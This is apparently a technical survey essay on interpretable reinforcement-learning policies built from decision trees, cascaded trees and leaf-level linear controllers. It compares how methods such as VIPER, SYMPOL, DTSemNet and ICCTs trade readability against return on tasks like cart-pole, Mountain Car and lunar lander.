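# Hierarchical and modular policies as a route to interpretability, and the problem of non-linear features

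## What makes a policy readable

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. It may give one definite action for each state or a probability for each possible action (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). The return is the total reward the policy collects in one episode. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

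Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a standard practice task, is a simple example of all of this. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The state consists of two numerical features, position (from −1.2 to 0.6) and velocity (from −0.07 to 0.07). The three discrete actions are accelerate left, coast, and accelerate right. Every step gives a reward of −1, and the episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. The engine is weaker than gravity on the steep parts of the slope, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain height. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* has the same valley and features, but the action is continuous, so the agent can pick any force between −1 and 1.

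Most policies that do well on harder tasks are neural networks with too many weights for anyone to follow by hand. One alternative is to build the policy from small parts that a person can read, and to stack these parts as the task gets harder.

### Trees and linear rules

A decision tree is a set of nested tests with an action at each leaf. In an axis-aligned tree, every test compares one feature with a threshold. Mountain Car needs only one test: if velocity > 0, accelerate right; otherwise, accelerate left. The car always pushes in the direction it is moving, so each swing carries it higher until it clears the hill. Anyone who knows what velocity is can check this policy in seconds and see why it works.

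Other tasks have slanted boundaries. In cart-pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. *CDT* (Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020) quotes a hand-written solution that pushes right if 3θ + θ̇ > 0 and left otherwise, where θ is the pole's angle and θ̇ its angular velocity. This is an oblique tree with a single test, on a weighted sum of two features. The test also makes intuitive sense, since a pole that leans right but is already swinging back fast enough does not need a push to the right. An axis-aligned tree can cut the plane of θ and θ̇ only along horizontal and vertical lines, so it must approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase, and each step requires another test. The oblique tree is smaller, but its one test uses a quantity with no everyday name.

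A linear policy does without the tree. It computes one weighted sum for each discrete action and takes the action with the highest score; if the action is continuous, a weighted sum can be the force itself. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car:

- left: 0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
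- coast: −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
- right: −0.763 × position + 8.237 × velocity + 0.054

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02 the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car accelerates right. These scores are easy to compute, but seeing what the policy does takes more work. Subtracting the first line from the third shows that "right" scores higher than "left" whenever 39.07 × velocity > 1.73 × position + 0.52. This is roughly the one-test tree, with a velocity threshold that rises as the car moves to the right.

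Ordinary trees have a practical drawback, which is that their yes-or-no tests give gradient descent (the standard way of training networks, by many small adjustments) nothing to adjust. A soft tree replaces each test with a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − c)))

Here w·x is a weighted sum of the features, c is the threshold and α sets how sharply the probability changes around it. With the cart-pole weights 3 and 1, c = 0 and α = 1, a pole at θ = 0.05 and θ̇ = −0.4 gives w·x = −0.25, which means a 44 per cent chance of taking the branch that pushes right. The output of the whole tree is an average over all its leaves, each weighted by the probability of reaching it. This averaging makes the tree trainable but hard to read, because every leaf contributes to every action.

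Hardening turns the differentiable tree back into an ordinary one. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, keep only the feature with the largest weight in each test, divide the threshold by that weight, and let each leaf return its most likely action. In the cart-pole example, 3θ + θ̇ > 0 becomes θ > 0, and the preferred action in the state just described changes from left to right. The effect on performance depends on the task. In their experiments, hardening lowered the average return on cart-pole only from 500 to 499.5, but on lunar lander, a simulated landing with eight features, making the tree readable in this way lowered the return from 97.9 to −88.

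### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished three properties that people often call interpretability.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, as when a node in a medical tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". Algorithmic transparency concerns what can be proved about where training will end up. For example, training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution.

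A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Silva and colleagues studied a soft tree with one test in a toy task with four states. The tree is trivial to simulate, but when they trained its threshold by Q-learning, which fits estimates of the Q-values, the updates vanished at five different thresholds, only one of which was the best. With policy-gradient training, which adjusts the action probabilities directly, the updates vanished at only one threshold, about 2.47, close to the optimum of 2.5.

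Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently readable. A deep enough tree, or a linear model with enough inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Models with "highly engineered or anonymous features" are also not decomposable, however simple their arithmetic. Lipton added that linear models often need such features to match the accuracy of deep networks, which work on nearly raw data, so a model with simple arithmetic may depend on inputs that nobody understands. Even familiar inputs can mislead. The weight on flu vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age.

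For a policy made of parts, the first two senses matter most. A module is a part with its own inputs and outputs that a person can inspect separately. It is readable if someone can follow its computation by hand and knows what its inputs mean.

### Readable by design, or a readable copy

Researchers can train a readable policy directly, as Silva and colleagues did with soft trees, although they hardened the trees at the end. They can also train a network first and then fit a simple model to its actions, which is called distillation. Saulières counts 54 works on policies that are understandable by design and 34 on readable copies, half of which use decision trees.

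The standard early example of a copy is VIPER, from *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018). It fits a tree to the network's behavior, building on an older method called DAgger. DAgger runs the current tree, looks up what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, adds those examples to the training data and fits a new tree, over and over. It does this because the tree's small mistakes lead it into states the network never visited, and a record of the network's own run has no examples for those states.

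VIPER adds a sense of what is at stake. Each state gets a weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects from state s, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action there. Where a wrong move hardly matters, the weight is close to zero. Where it would lose the game, the weight is large, and the algorithm draws that state more often when it fits the next tree. At the end it keeps the tree with the best return. On Atari Pong, with seven features describing the ball and the paddle, VIPER reached a perfect score with 769 nodes, and DAgger needed 7,967. VIPER's trees are still not the best available trade of size against performance, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out.

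Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly so that they could verify a policy, meaning prove what it will do. Being able to read the tree did help them once. In a toy version of Pong, their 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle could miss the ball. They looked at the tree, found the region where it chose a plainly bad action, added one condition at the top and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

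The original network did not have that fault. A copy is a separate policy with its own errors, which matters if the copy is meant to explain the network. The usual check is fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action, but it is a weak one. Bastani and colleagues constructed a corridor in which the best policy is to walk left and then, at one cell, step down to the prize. A policy that always walks left agrees with the best policy in every other cell but earns no reward. Always walking right leads to a slightly smaller prize at the other end, so it earns nearly the full reward despite disagreeing with the best policy almost everywhere.

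Copies are also unstable. Ding and colleagues distilled one hand-written lunar-lander policy into soft trees several times, with the same data and settings. By their measure of the distance between two trees' weights, the copies were only slightly closer to the original policy (0.84) than to random trees (0.92), and they were 0.50 from each other. This is not a problem when the tree is deployed *instead of* the network, because the tree is then the policy and its explanation is exact. The tree should then be judged by its return, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a distilled tree performs poorly whenever trees approximate the expert badly. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) allowed their trees up to 1,024 leaves. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, the tree's return was 5,023 and the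 network's was 8,898. On one version of lunar lander, the tree did better than the network, 233 to 149.

### What the usual measures count

Asking people whether they can follow a policy is slow and expensive, so most papers count something instead.

| Stand-in for readability | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves or nodes | The size of the whole tree | How few of the tests apply in any one state, and how complicated each test is |
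| Parameters | Every weight and threshold | How the numbers fit together, and how many of them one decision needs |
| Length of the decision path | The tests between the top of the tree and the leaf, for one state | The effort of grasping the policy as a whole |

These measures can give very different results for the same policy. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees of depth 15 with about 1,800 internal nodes for each agent. A person could trace any single decision in at most 15 tests, but reading an agent's whole policy would mean going through about 1,800 leaves. The paper describes the features that the tests use most often as providing an "interpretable audit trail", a description that fits a single path better than the whole tree.

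Lipton had already split simulatability in this way, into the size of the model and the length of one calculation. Kohler and colleagues turned this split into measurements. They distilled networks into roughly 40,000 small policies (linear rules, both kinds of hard tree, and small networks), then wrote policies out as plain step-by-step programs and recorded their running time per action and file size. Trees were more readable than networks when judged by running time, but when judged by file size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. So a claim that one kind of policy is more readable than another means little unless the measure is named.

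None of these counts measures how easy the inputs are to understand, so a test on "velocity" counts the same as a test on "feature 37". In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) gave child-welfare screeners explanations of a risk score. The score came from a simple linear model with more than 400 inputs, which people had chosen by hand and worded in plain language. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the inputs, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE", and not from the model. Ringer and Tokic, who use leaf count themselves, concede that a larger tree may be easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are clear.

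### Two open questions

A tree with 9,757 nodes, which is what VIPER needed for the half-cheetah, is not readable the way a tree with one test is. Modular policies are meant to handle hard tasks with several small trees or formulas instead of one huge one. The modules often form a hierarchy in which low-level policies, called skills, each handle a subtask, and a high-level policy chooses which skill acts. Hierarchical policies are the largest group among the understandable-by-design works in Saulières's survey, with 20 of the 54. However, the technique was originally developed to improve performance, and interpretability was the goal in only 12 of the 20.

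In a 2020 paper, Ding and colleagues described a policy in which one small tree computes features for another. They expected the design to extend to "hierarchical architectures with more interpretable modules", but had not tried deeper stacks because, they warned, a policy gets harder to interpret as its structure grows more complicated. They therefore left it to later experiments to test whether a stack of readable modules is itself readable.

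The second question concerns the feature transformation, the function that turns raw observations into the quantities a policy reasons over. Theirs was linear, so it only took weighted sums. They expected to need non-linear transformations for harder tasks and continuous actions, "while preserving interpretability", but did not say how. A non-linear feature can still be readable. In Mountain Car, the quantity velocity²/2 + 0.0025 × sin(3 × position)/3 is non-linear in both velocity and position, yet anyone who has studied mechanics will recognise it as the car's energy. A policy could compare it with a threshold to decide whether a car moving right can coast to the flag. A neural network might learn to compute nearly the same number, and a decision tree could apply the same single test to it, but the reader would see only an unnamed output compared with a threshold.

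## Decision trees that learn their own linear features

Ding and colleagues developed their 2020 design from a hand-written lunar lander policy that came with OpenAI's Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium. The policy first computes "angle-to-do", which is roughly how much the craft still has to turn, and "hover-to-do", which is roughly how hard it has to brake its fall. The formulas for these two numbers vary with the situation. The policy then uses the numbers to decide which engine to fire.

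Ding and colleagues rewrote this policy as an ordinary decision tree and found a lot of repetition. A tree cannot store an intermediate result, so it has to repeat the part that chooses the engine under every branch that ends in a different formula. If one tree could compute the two numbers and pass them to a second tree that chooses the engine, that part would appear only once. They called this a cascading decision tree.

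### Two trees in a row

The first tree, or feature tree, reads the observation x. Its tests are those of a soft tree, with the threshold now counted among the weights w:

p(left) = σ(w·x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The leaves of the feature tree hold no actions. Each leaf holds K lists of weights and computes K weighted sums of the observation:

f_k = w̃_k·x, for k = 0, 1, …, K − 1

These K numbers are the learned features. The second tree, or decision tree, has the same kind of tests, but on the features:

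p(left) = σ(w′·f)

Each of its leaves holds one number c for every action and turns these numbers into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(c_a) / Σ_b exp(c_b)

The probability of reaching a given feature leaf and then a given action leaf is the product of the two path probabilities, so gradient descent can train both trees together. After training, the policy uses only the most probable leaf of each tree. Ding and colleagues accept the small loss of accuracy so that the reader has only one set of features and one action leaf to examine.

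All the feature leaves share one decision tree, which keeps the policy small. With R inputs, O actions, a feature tree of depth d₁ and a decision tree of depth d₂, the cascade has

(R + 1)(2^d₁ − 1) + K·R·2^d₁ + (K + 1)(2^d₂ − 1) + O·2^d₂

parameters, and a soft tree of depth d has (R + 1)(2^d − 1) + O·2^d. Lunar lander has 8 inputs and 4 actions. For K = 4 and depths 2 and 3, the cascade's parameters are:

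- 3 tests in the feature tree with 9 numbers each: 27
- 4 feature leaves, each with 4 sums of 8 weights: 128
- 7 tests in the decision tree with 5 numbers each: 35
- 8 action leaves with 4 numbers each: 32

That makes 222, about 45 per cent less than the 31 × 9 + 32 × 4 = 407 for a soft tree of depth 5. The text of the 2020 paper gives 343 for the soft tree, and so a saving of around 35 per cent, but this must be a slip, since the paper's formula and results table both give 407.

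This saving applies to the whole policy, though, not to a single decision. Working out one action by hand takes 60 multiplications with this cascade (16 for the two feature-tree tests, 32 for the features and 12 for the three decision-tree tests) and 40 with the soft tree. With K = 2, the value in the lunar-lander experiments, the cascade needs 38, about the same as the soft tree.

### Why linear stages collapse

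A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Take an imaginary cascade for cart-pole, with p and v for the cart's position and velocity, in which one feature leaf computes

f₀ = 3θ + θ̇ and f₁ = p + 2v

and the decision tree tests whether 2f₀ − 0.5f₁ > 0. Substituting the definitions gives 6θ + 2θ̇ − 0.5p − v > 0, which is an ordinary oblique test on the raw observation.

The same substitution works in general. If the rows of a matrix T hold the weights of one feature leaf, then f = Tx, and

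w′·f = w′·(Tx) = (Tᵀw′)·x

Replacing each feature leaf with its own copy of the decision tree, with the substituted weights, therefore gives a single oblique tree of depth d₁ + d₂. In the example with depths 2 and 3, this tree has 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 tests, as many as the soft tree of depth 5. The argument also holds for the soft version, because the path probabilities multiply in the same way. So a plain oblique tree can represent every policy that a linear cascade of the same total depth can, and a further linear stage only adds another matrix to the product.

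The cascade needs fewer weights because it reuses the same decision tree. In the plain tree of depth 5, the 28 tests below the second level have 224 separate weights on the inputs. The cascade builds the same 28 tests from 28 weights in the decision tree and 128 in the feature leaves. If the task repeats itself, as the lunar-lander heuristic does, there is less to learn, and a reader can study the decision tree once instead of four times.

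Ding and colleagues argue that this does not limit what the policy can represent. They collect the weights of all M tests that a task needs into a matrix W with M rows and R columns, and write it as a product W = W′T, where T turns the R inputs into K features. The product has fewer numbers than W (MK + KR instead of MR) whenever K < MR/(M + R). For 31 tests on 8 inputs, this holds for K up to 6. However, such a product exists only if W has rank K or less, meaning that every test the task needs is a mixture of the same K weighted sums. The argument also uses a single T for the whole feature tree, whereas in the actual model each feature leaf has its own. The separate matrices make the cascade more flexible than the argument assumes, but they also add parameters.

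They also make it harder to read. Suppose that another leaf of the imaginary cart-pole cascade computes f₀ = θ + θ̇ and f₁ = p. The test 2f₀ − 0.5f₁ > 0 is unchanged, but for states that arrive from this leaf it means 2θ + 2θ̇ − 0.5p > 0. To check a decision, a reader has to find which feature leaf the state reached, look up that leaf's weights and substitute them into every test that follows. This hardly matters in the hand-written lunar-lander policy, because "angle-to-do" is about turning whichever formula applies, but nothing in a cascade's training ensures that the learned f₀ keeps one meaning.

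### What hardening does to a cascade

Ding and colleagues first tested cascades as copies. Hand-written policies for cart-pole and lunar lander played 10,000 episodes each, and the researchers trained soft trees and cascades with K = 2 to predict the recorded actions, five times per setting. They then hardened the trees by the procedure of Silva and colleagues, which leaves one feature in each test. The table gives fidelity to the hand-written policy and average return. (Gymnasium counts a return of 200 as solving lunar lander, and 500 is the maximum in cart-pole.)

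| Task and policy | Fidelity, soft | Fidelity, hardened | Return, soft | Return, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, soft tree of depth 3 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 500 | 42.5 |
| Cart-pole, cascade 2+2 | 96.6% | 81.9% | 500 | 488.8 |
| Lunar lander, soft tree of depth 5 | 87.6% | 51.6% | 191.3 | −93.7 |
| Lunar lander, cascade 3+2 | 90.4% | 64.6% | 199.5 | 7.1 |
| Lunar lander, cascade 3+3 | 90.4% | 46.8% | 173.0 | −210.5 |

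The cart-pole cascade probably still works after hardening because hardening changes only the tests. The feature leaves keep their weighted sums, so a decision-tree test reduced to one learned feature can still use a combination such as 3θ + θ̇. Hardening the soft tree removes its weighted sums, so it can test only the raw inputs.

On lunar lander this protection is not enough, and the 3+3 cascade lost 384 points when hardened. The returns are noisy, with standard deviations above 100 in nearly every setting, so the ranking of the hardened policies means little. It is also unclear which of the two trees is more fragile. In the 3+2 cascade, the return was 150.8 after hardening only the decision tree and −14.2 after hardening only the feature tree. But in the 3+3 cascade, hardening only the decision tree reduced the return to −91.5.

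Hardening makes each test yes-or-no and reduces it to a single feature. The soft cascades already follow a single leaf in each tree when they act, so if the "soft" figures come from policies run this way, they already include most of the effect of the yes-or-no change. In that case, the lost features are probably the main cause. The rule for choosing which feature to keep is also crude. As both papers write it, the rule picks the largest weight rather than the largest absolute weight, so a test on −5θ + 0.1v would keep the cart's velocity and drop the angle. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units.

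The feature leaves are the hardest part of a cascade to read, and hardening does little to simplify them. The hardened 3+3 cascade still has 188 parameters, and 128 of them are the weights in those leaves.

In a second set of experiments, Ding and colleagues trained the trees directly by reinforcement learning, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Cascades learned faster and reached higher returns than soft trees with a similar number of parameters, but they did not always learn as fast as networks at least six times their size. In a cart-pole cascade of depths 1 and 2, the pole's angle and angular velocity had much larger weights than the cart's position and velocity. When the researchers ignored the small weights, the remaining features were close to wθ + θ̇, which is nearly the hand-written rule. The single feature learned for Mountain Car was harder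 to interpret. It mixed position and velocity, and the researchers suggested that it might estimate a future or previous position. This is sensible, since position plus ten times velocity is roughly where the car will be ten steps later, but they had to supply that interpretation themselves.

### Copies that differ from run to run

The instability that Ding and colleagues found in distilled soft trees also affects cascades. To measure it, they expressed the decision-tree weights in terms of the raw inputs and calculated the distances between trees. On cart-pole, cascades of depths 1 and 2 were 0.07 from each other and 1.05 from random trees. On lunar lander, the 3+3 cascades were 0.53 from each other, 0.83 from random trees and 0.86 from the hand-written policy they had learned to copy, so by this measure they resembled random trees slightly more than that policy. The researchers describe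 cascades as generally more stable than soft trees, but this holds only for cart-pole. On lunar lander, the soft trees were slightly more stable, at 0.50.

Three soft trees of depth 5 differed considerably in which inputs were important during the same recorded episode, even though their fidelities were all between 96 and 98 per cent. Ding and colleagues concluded that copying a policy into soft trees is not a suitable way to explain the original policy.

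These distances don't account for another way the features can vary. In any cascade with two features, one can replace f₀ with g = f₀ + f₁ and adjust the decision tree to match. The test 2f₀ + f₁ > 0 becomes 2g − f₁ > 0, and the policy acts the same in every state. There are infinitely many such rewrites, so two training runs could arrive at the same behavior with features that look unrelated. After hardening, the two versions no longer behave the same, because the original test keeps only f₀ while the rewritten one keeps g, which still includes f₁. Ding and colleagues list "well-regularized intermediate features" as future work. Singling out one version would require some rule of that kind, such as a penalty on every non-zero weight.

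### Deeper and parallel cascades

Ding and colleagues sketched two larger designs. In one, three feature trees are arranged in sequence, each computing features for the next, and the decision tree comes last. In the other, two feature trees work in parallel, possibly on different parts of the observation, and the decision tree receives all their features. They tested neither because they were concerned about interpretability, although they thought a hierarchy was among the best ways to add capacity while keeping a policy as simple as possible.

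The algebra suggests that the parallel design would probably be much easier to read than the sequential one. Both reduce to a single oblique tree as long as every stage is linear. If the three feature trees in a row each have depth 2, the last set of features has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible definitions in terms of the raw observation, one for each route through the three trees. The freedom to rewrite features also returns between each pair of consecutive stages. With two trees of depth 2 side by side, each feature has only four definitions, and if one tree takes only angles and the other only positions, each feature depends on only one kind of input.

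If anyone has since built and tested either design, the result is not widely known. The best-known later methods train a single tree and mainly address the damage from hardening.

### Training the hard tree from the start

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which trains an ordinary axis-aligned tree by policy gradient. Each node stores a score and a threshold for every input. When the tree acts, each node uses only the input with the highest score and rounds the result of its test to yes or no. The algorithm ignores this rounding when it computes gradients, a trick called the straight-through estimator. The gradients are therefore approximate, but the rewards always come from the same tree that a person would read.

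*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) defines the "information loss" in the SYMPOL paper's title as the gap between the policy a researcher trains and the one they end up using. Marton and colleagues found that the two policies' returns differed by 3.1 standard deviations for hardened soft trees, 3.4 for small trees distilled from networks, and practically zero for SYMPOL. On a pendulum task, SYMPOL's return was −323, compared with −1,343 for a hardened soft tree and −191 for a network. After pruning, SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average.

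Avoiding information loss does not guarantee a good policy. On lunar lander, SYMPOL's return was −57, better than the hardened soft tree's −221 but far below the network's 241. The soft tree's return was already −124 before hardening, so hardening did not cause most of its shortfall on this task.

Reading a SYMPOL tree helped Marton and colleagues predict one agent's failure. They trained the agent to walk around lava to a goal in a small grid world, and it succeeded every time. The tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. As they expected, it got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. They then retrained it with random positions, and the new tree showed that it had learned to look for the goal.

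*SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) uses no gradients and applies to problems with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. It computes the value of every state under the current tree, searches for the tree that does best according to those values, and repeats. The search divides the set of possible trees into smaller and smaller regions and discards a region once an upper bound shows that it cannot contain the best tree. The bound is quick to compute because it uses the best tree in the region for each state separately, which can only overestimate what one shared tree could achieve.

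Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT, the method from *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, on nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, using trees of depth 3 and an hour of computing. SPOT did better on five and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, worse on three and equally well on one. Some differences were large in both directions. The return rose from 0.05 to 0.64 on one network-protocol problem and fell from 0.81 to 0.65 on a pursuit game. Xiong and colleagues prove that repeated searches reach the best policy if the trees can represent it, but a tree of depth 3 often can't.

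In the pursuit game, a tiger chases an antelope on a five-by-five grid. SPOT's tree covers all 625 states with eight easy-to-read rules, such as what to do when the antelope is near the left wall. But no single axis-aligned test can check whether the antelope is to the left of the tiger, because that depends on the difference between two coordinates. This difference is a linear feature, which a cascade could compute once and use throughout.

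### Keeping the weighted sums

If the damage comes from cutting each test to one feature, a hard tree that keeps its weighted sums should do well. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) trains such trees with DTSemNet, a method that rewrites the tree as an equivalent network. Test i computes a weighted sum I_i, and its sign decides the branch. Each leaf's score is the sum of |I_i| over all the tests in the tree, except those on the leaf's path that the current state fails. The leaf that the state reaches has no failed tests on its path, so it always has the highest score. For policies with discrete actions, gradient descent can work on these scores directly, without rounding, and the trained network converts back into exactly the same tree.

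The lunar-lander results of several methods can be compared, although the experiments differ in training and setup. Panda and colleagues ran two older methods, ICCT and DGT, for comparison. Both train hard trees with approximate gradients, as SYMPOL does.

| Method | What each test uses | Size | Return | Network in the same experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues) | One input | About 50 nodes on average over all tasks | −57 | 241 |
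| ICCT (Panda and colleagues) | One input | Depth 5 | −85 | 245 |
| DGT (Panda and colleagues) | Weighted sum | Depth 5 | 183.6 | 245 |
| DTSemNet (Panda and colleagues) | Weighted sum | Depth 5 | 252.5 | 245 |

ICCT and DGT differ in other details too, but the 269-point gap between them suggests that the restriction to one input causes most of the loss. Exact gradients add another 69 points. Panda and colleagues also report a classification experiment that separates the two parts of hardening, using adaptive neural trees, whose tests are small neural networks. Making those tests yes-or-no, without reducing any of them to one feature, lowered accuracy by 0 to 8 percentage points on eight datasets. Hardening lowered the fidelity of the lunar-lander cascades in the first table by much more, 26 to 44 points.

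Tests on single inputs can still be enough if the tree is large. VIPER's trees use only such tests, and Panda and colleagues got a return of 86.7 from them at depth 5. They report that VIPER can do about as well as DTSemNet on lunar lander, but needs more than 1,300 leaves, compared with DTSemNet's 32. DTSemNet's tree has only 31 tests, but each has eight weights and a threshold, for a total of 279 numbers, not counting the actions. A cascade could reduce that total by sharing features. Exact training should work for a cascade too, since the substituted weights are only products of weights that gradient descent can already adjust, but Panda and colleagues trained only single trees.

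## Continuous actions from a choice among small linear controllers

In lunar lander with discrete actions, a tree only has to choose which engine to fire. In the continuous version, it also has to choose how hard to fire it. An ordinary tree does this badly because each leaf holds one fixed action, so a tree with 32 leaves can output at most 32 different actions. The problem gets worse with more motors. The half-cheetah has six joints, so each leaf holds six torques, and a tree that could set each joint to one of three torques, in every combination, would need 3⁶ = 729 leaves.

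Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, tried fixed actions on Gymnasium's *Inverted Pendulum*, a simple balancing task like cart-pole but with a continuous force between −3 and 3 and a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, then distilled it into a tree of depth 7, which has at most 128 leaves. While recording the tree's training data, they added noise to the network's actions so that the data would include near-falls and recoveries. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching the network's perfect return.

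But it did so by rapidly switching between pushing left and pushing right. Suppose the two leaves nearest the balance point hold forces of 0.4 and −0.4. When the pole leans slightly, the network responds with a small push, but the tree has to use the full 0.4. The pole swings past upright, the tree pushes back with −0.4, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the episode. The switching doesn't affect the return, because the reward only counts steps. On a real machine, Al-Tamari and Kadour warn, it could cause severe wear. They suggest smoothing the output with a filter, but then the force would also depend on earlier outputs, and a reader could no longer work it out from one leaf.

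They also gave the tree an extra input called "pole urgency", θ + K·θ̇, where K is a constant. This is a weighted sum with the same form as 3θ + θ̇ in the hand-written cart-pole rule, although they describe it as a way to approximate non-linear control. The input gives the tree slanted boundaries between its leaves but doesn't give it a finer choice of forces.

### A formula at each leaf

A leaf controller computes the action from the observation, so the action has no steps within a leaf. In the balancing task, a force proportional to 3θ + θ̇ shrinks smoothly to zero as the pole comes to rest. The tree is then a gate that selects which formula applies.

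Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, built trees of this kind and called them Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). (ICCTs are one of the two older methods that Panda and colleagues ran on lunar lander.) They trained the trees with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions that trains a policy alongside neural networks that estimate Q-values. Only the policy has to be readable, because the agent doesn't need the other networks after training.

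Each test in Paleja and colleagues' ICCT stores a weight for every feature but uses only the feature with the largest absolute weight. The tree makes this reduction every time it acts, as SYMPOL does, whereas Silva and colleagues made a similar reduction once, after training.

Their numerical example has two features, x = (2, 3), with weights (2, 1), a threshold of 1 and α = 1:

1. The first weight is larger, so the test keeps only the first feature. A softmax, which turns numbers into shares that add up to 1, gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The tree rounds these to 1 and 0.
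2. The test computes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. In a soft tree this would mean a 95 per cent chance of going left. The tree rounds this to 1 and goes left.

The finished test is simply x₁ > 0.5. To get a gradient through the rounding, the method writes each rounded value as

h = h_hard + h_soft − stop(h_soft)

where stop tells the software to treat a value as a constant. The last two terms cancel, so h is the rounded value, but its gradient is that of the soft one. This is the straight-through estimator. In the example, the second feature had no effect on the branch, but its weight still receives updates. If it grows larger than the first weight, the test switches to the second feature.

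The leaf controllers use the same trick. For each action, a leaf picks e features and computes

action = Σ (β_j·x_j + φ_j)

over those features, where β and φ are learned numbers. The designer sets e in advance. With e = 0 the leaves hold fixed actions, and with e equal to the number of inputs every formula uses everything. Paleja and colleagues also tried a penalty on large weights in place of a fixed e, but such a penalty makes weights small without making them exactly zero, so the formulas stay long.

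One leaf of their lunar-lander tree applies if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. Its formulas are:

- main engine: 2.1 × angle + 0.2
- side engines: 9.8 × angle − 0.5

At an angle of 0.05 radians, the outputs are about 0.31 and −0.01. A reader cannot tell from the formula alone what these numbers do, because that also depends on how the simulator uses them. In Gymnasium's version of the task, the side engines fire only if the second output is above 0.5 or below −0.5, so under this leaf they stay off while the angle is between 0 and about 0.10 radians.

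### Returns on six tasks

Paleja and colleagues compared ICCTs with networks of three sizes on two standard tasks and four driving tasks. In three of the driving tasks, the agent controls one car and tries to keep simulated traffic flowing smoothly. The table gives average returns over five training runs. The last column shows the best of the three networks on each task.

| Task (inputs, actions) | Fixed actions | One feature per formula | Two features | All features | Best network |
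|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (4, 1) | 984 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander (8, 2) | 192 | 190 | 258 | 301 | 299 |
| Lane keeping (12, 1) | 374 | 438 | 459 | 477 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring (44, 1) | 120.5 | 121.6 | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.8 |
| Multi-lane ring (66, 2) | 1,272 | 1,270 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,240 |
| Figure-8 (28, 1) | 1,004 | 1,072 | 1,089 | 994 | 1,104 |

The trade-off is clearest on lunar lander. With eight leaves, the return rose from 190 with one feature per formula to 301 with all eight, about the same as a network with 68,610 parameters (299). Two features per formula were enough to solve the task. In a separate test with two features per formula, increasing the number of leaves from 2 to 32 helped only slightly. On this task, then, lengthening the formulas improved performance more than adding formulas did.

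The traffic tasks gave different results. On the multi-lane ring, fixed actions did almost as well as any formula. On the figure-8 road, formulas with all 28 inputs did worse than those with two, and the best policy was a distilled tree with 16 leaves and fixed actions, with a return of 1,114. A few levels of acceleration seem to be enough for these tasks, and the jerkiness of fixed actions may matter less for a car in traffic than for a balancing pole.

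Hardening reduced returns as severely here as it did with discrete actions. On lunar lander, a soft tree with linear formulas at its leaves returned 289 before hardening and −127 after, while the ICCT with the same number of leaves and the same kind of formulas returned 301. Some methods add noise during training to explore different choices, and this also lowered returns. When Paleja and colleagues added noise to the selection of features, the one-feature tree's return fell from 190 to 113, and then to −20 when they removed the noise for the final hard tree.

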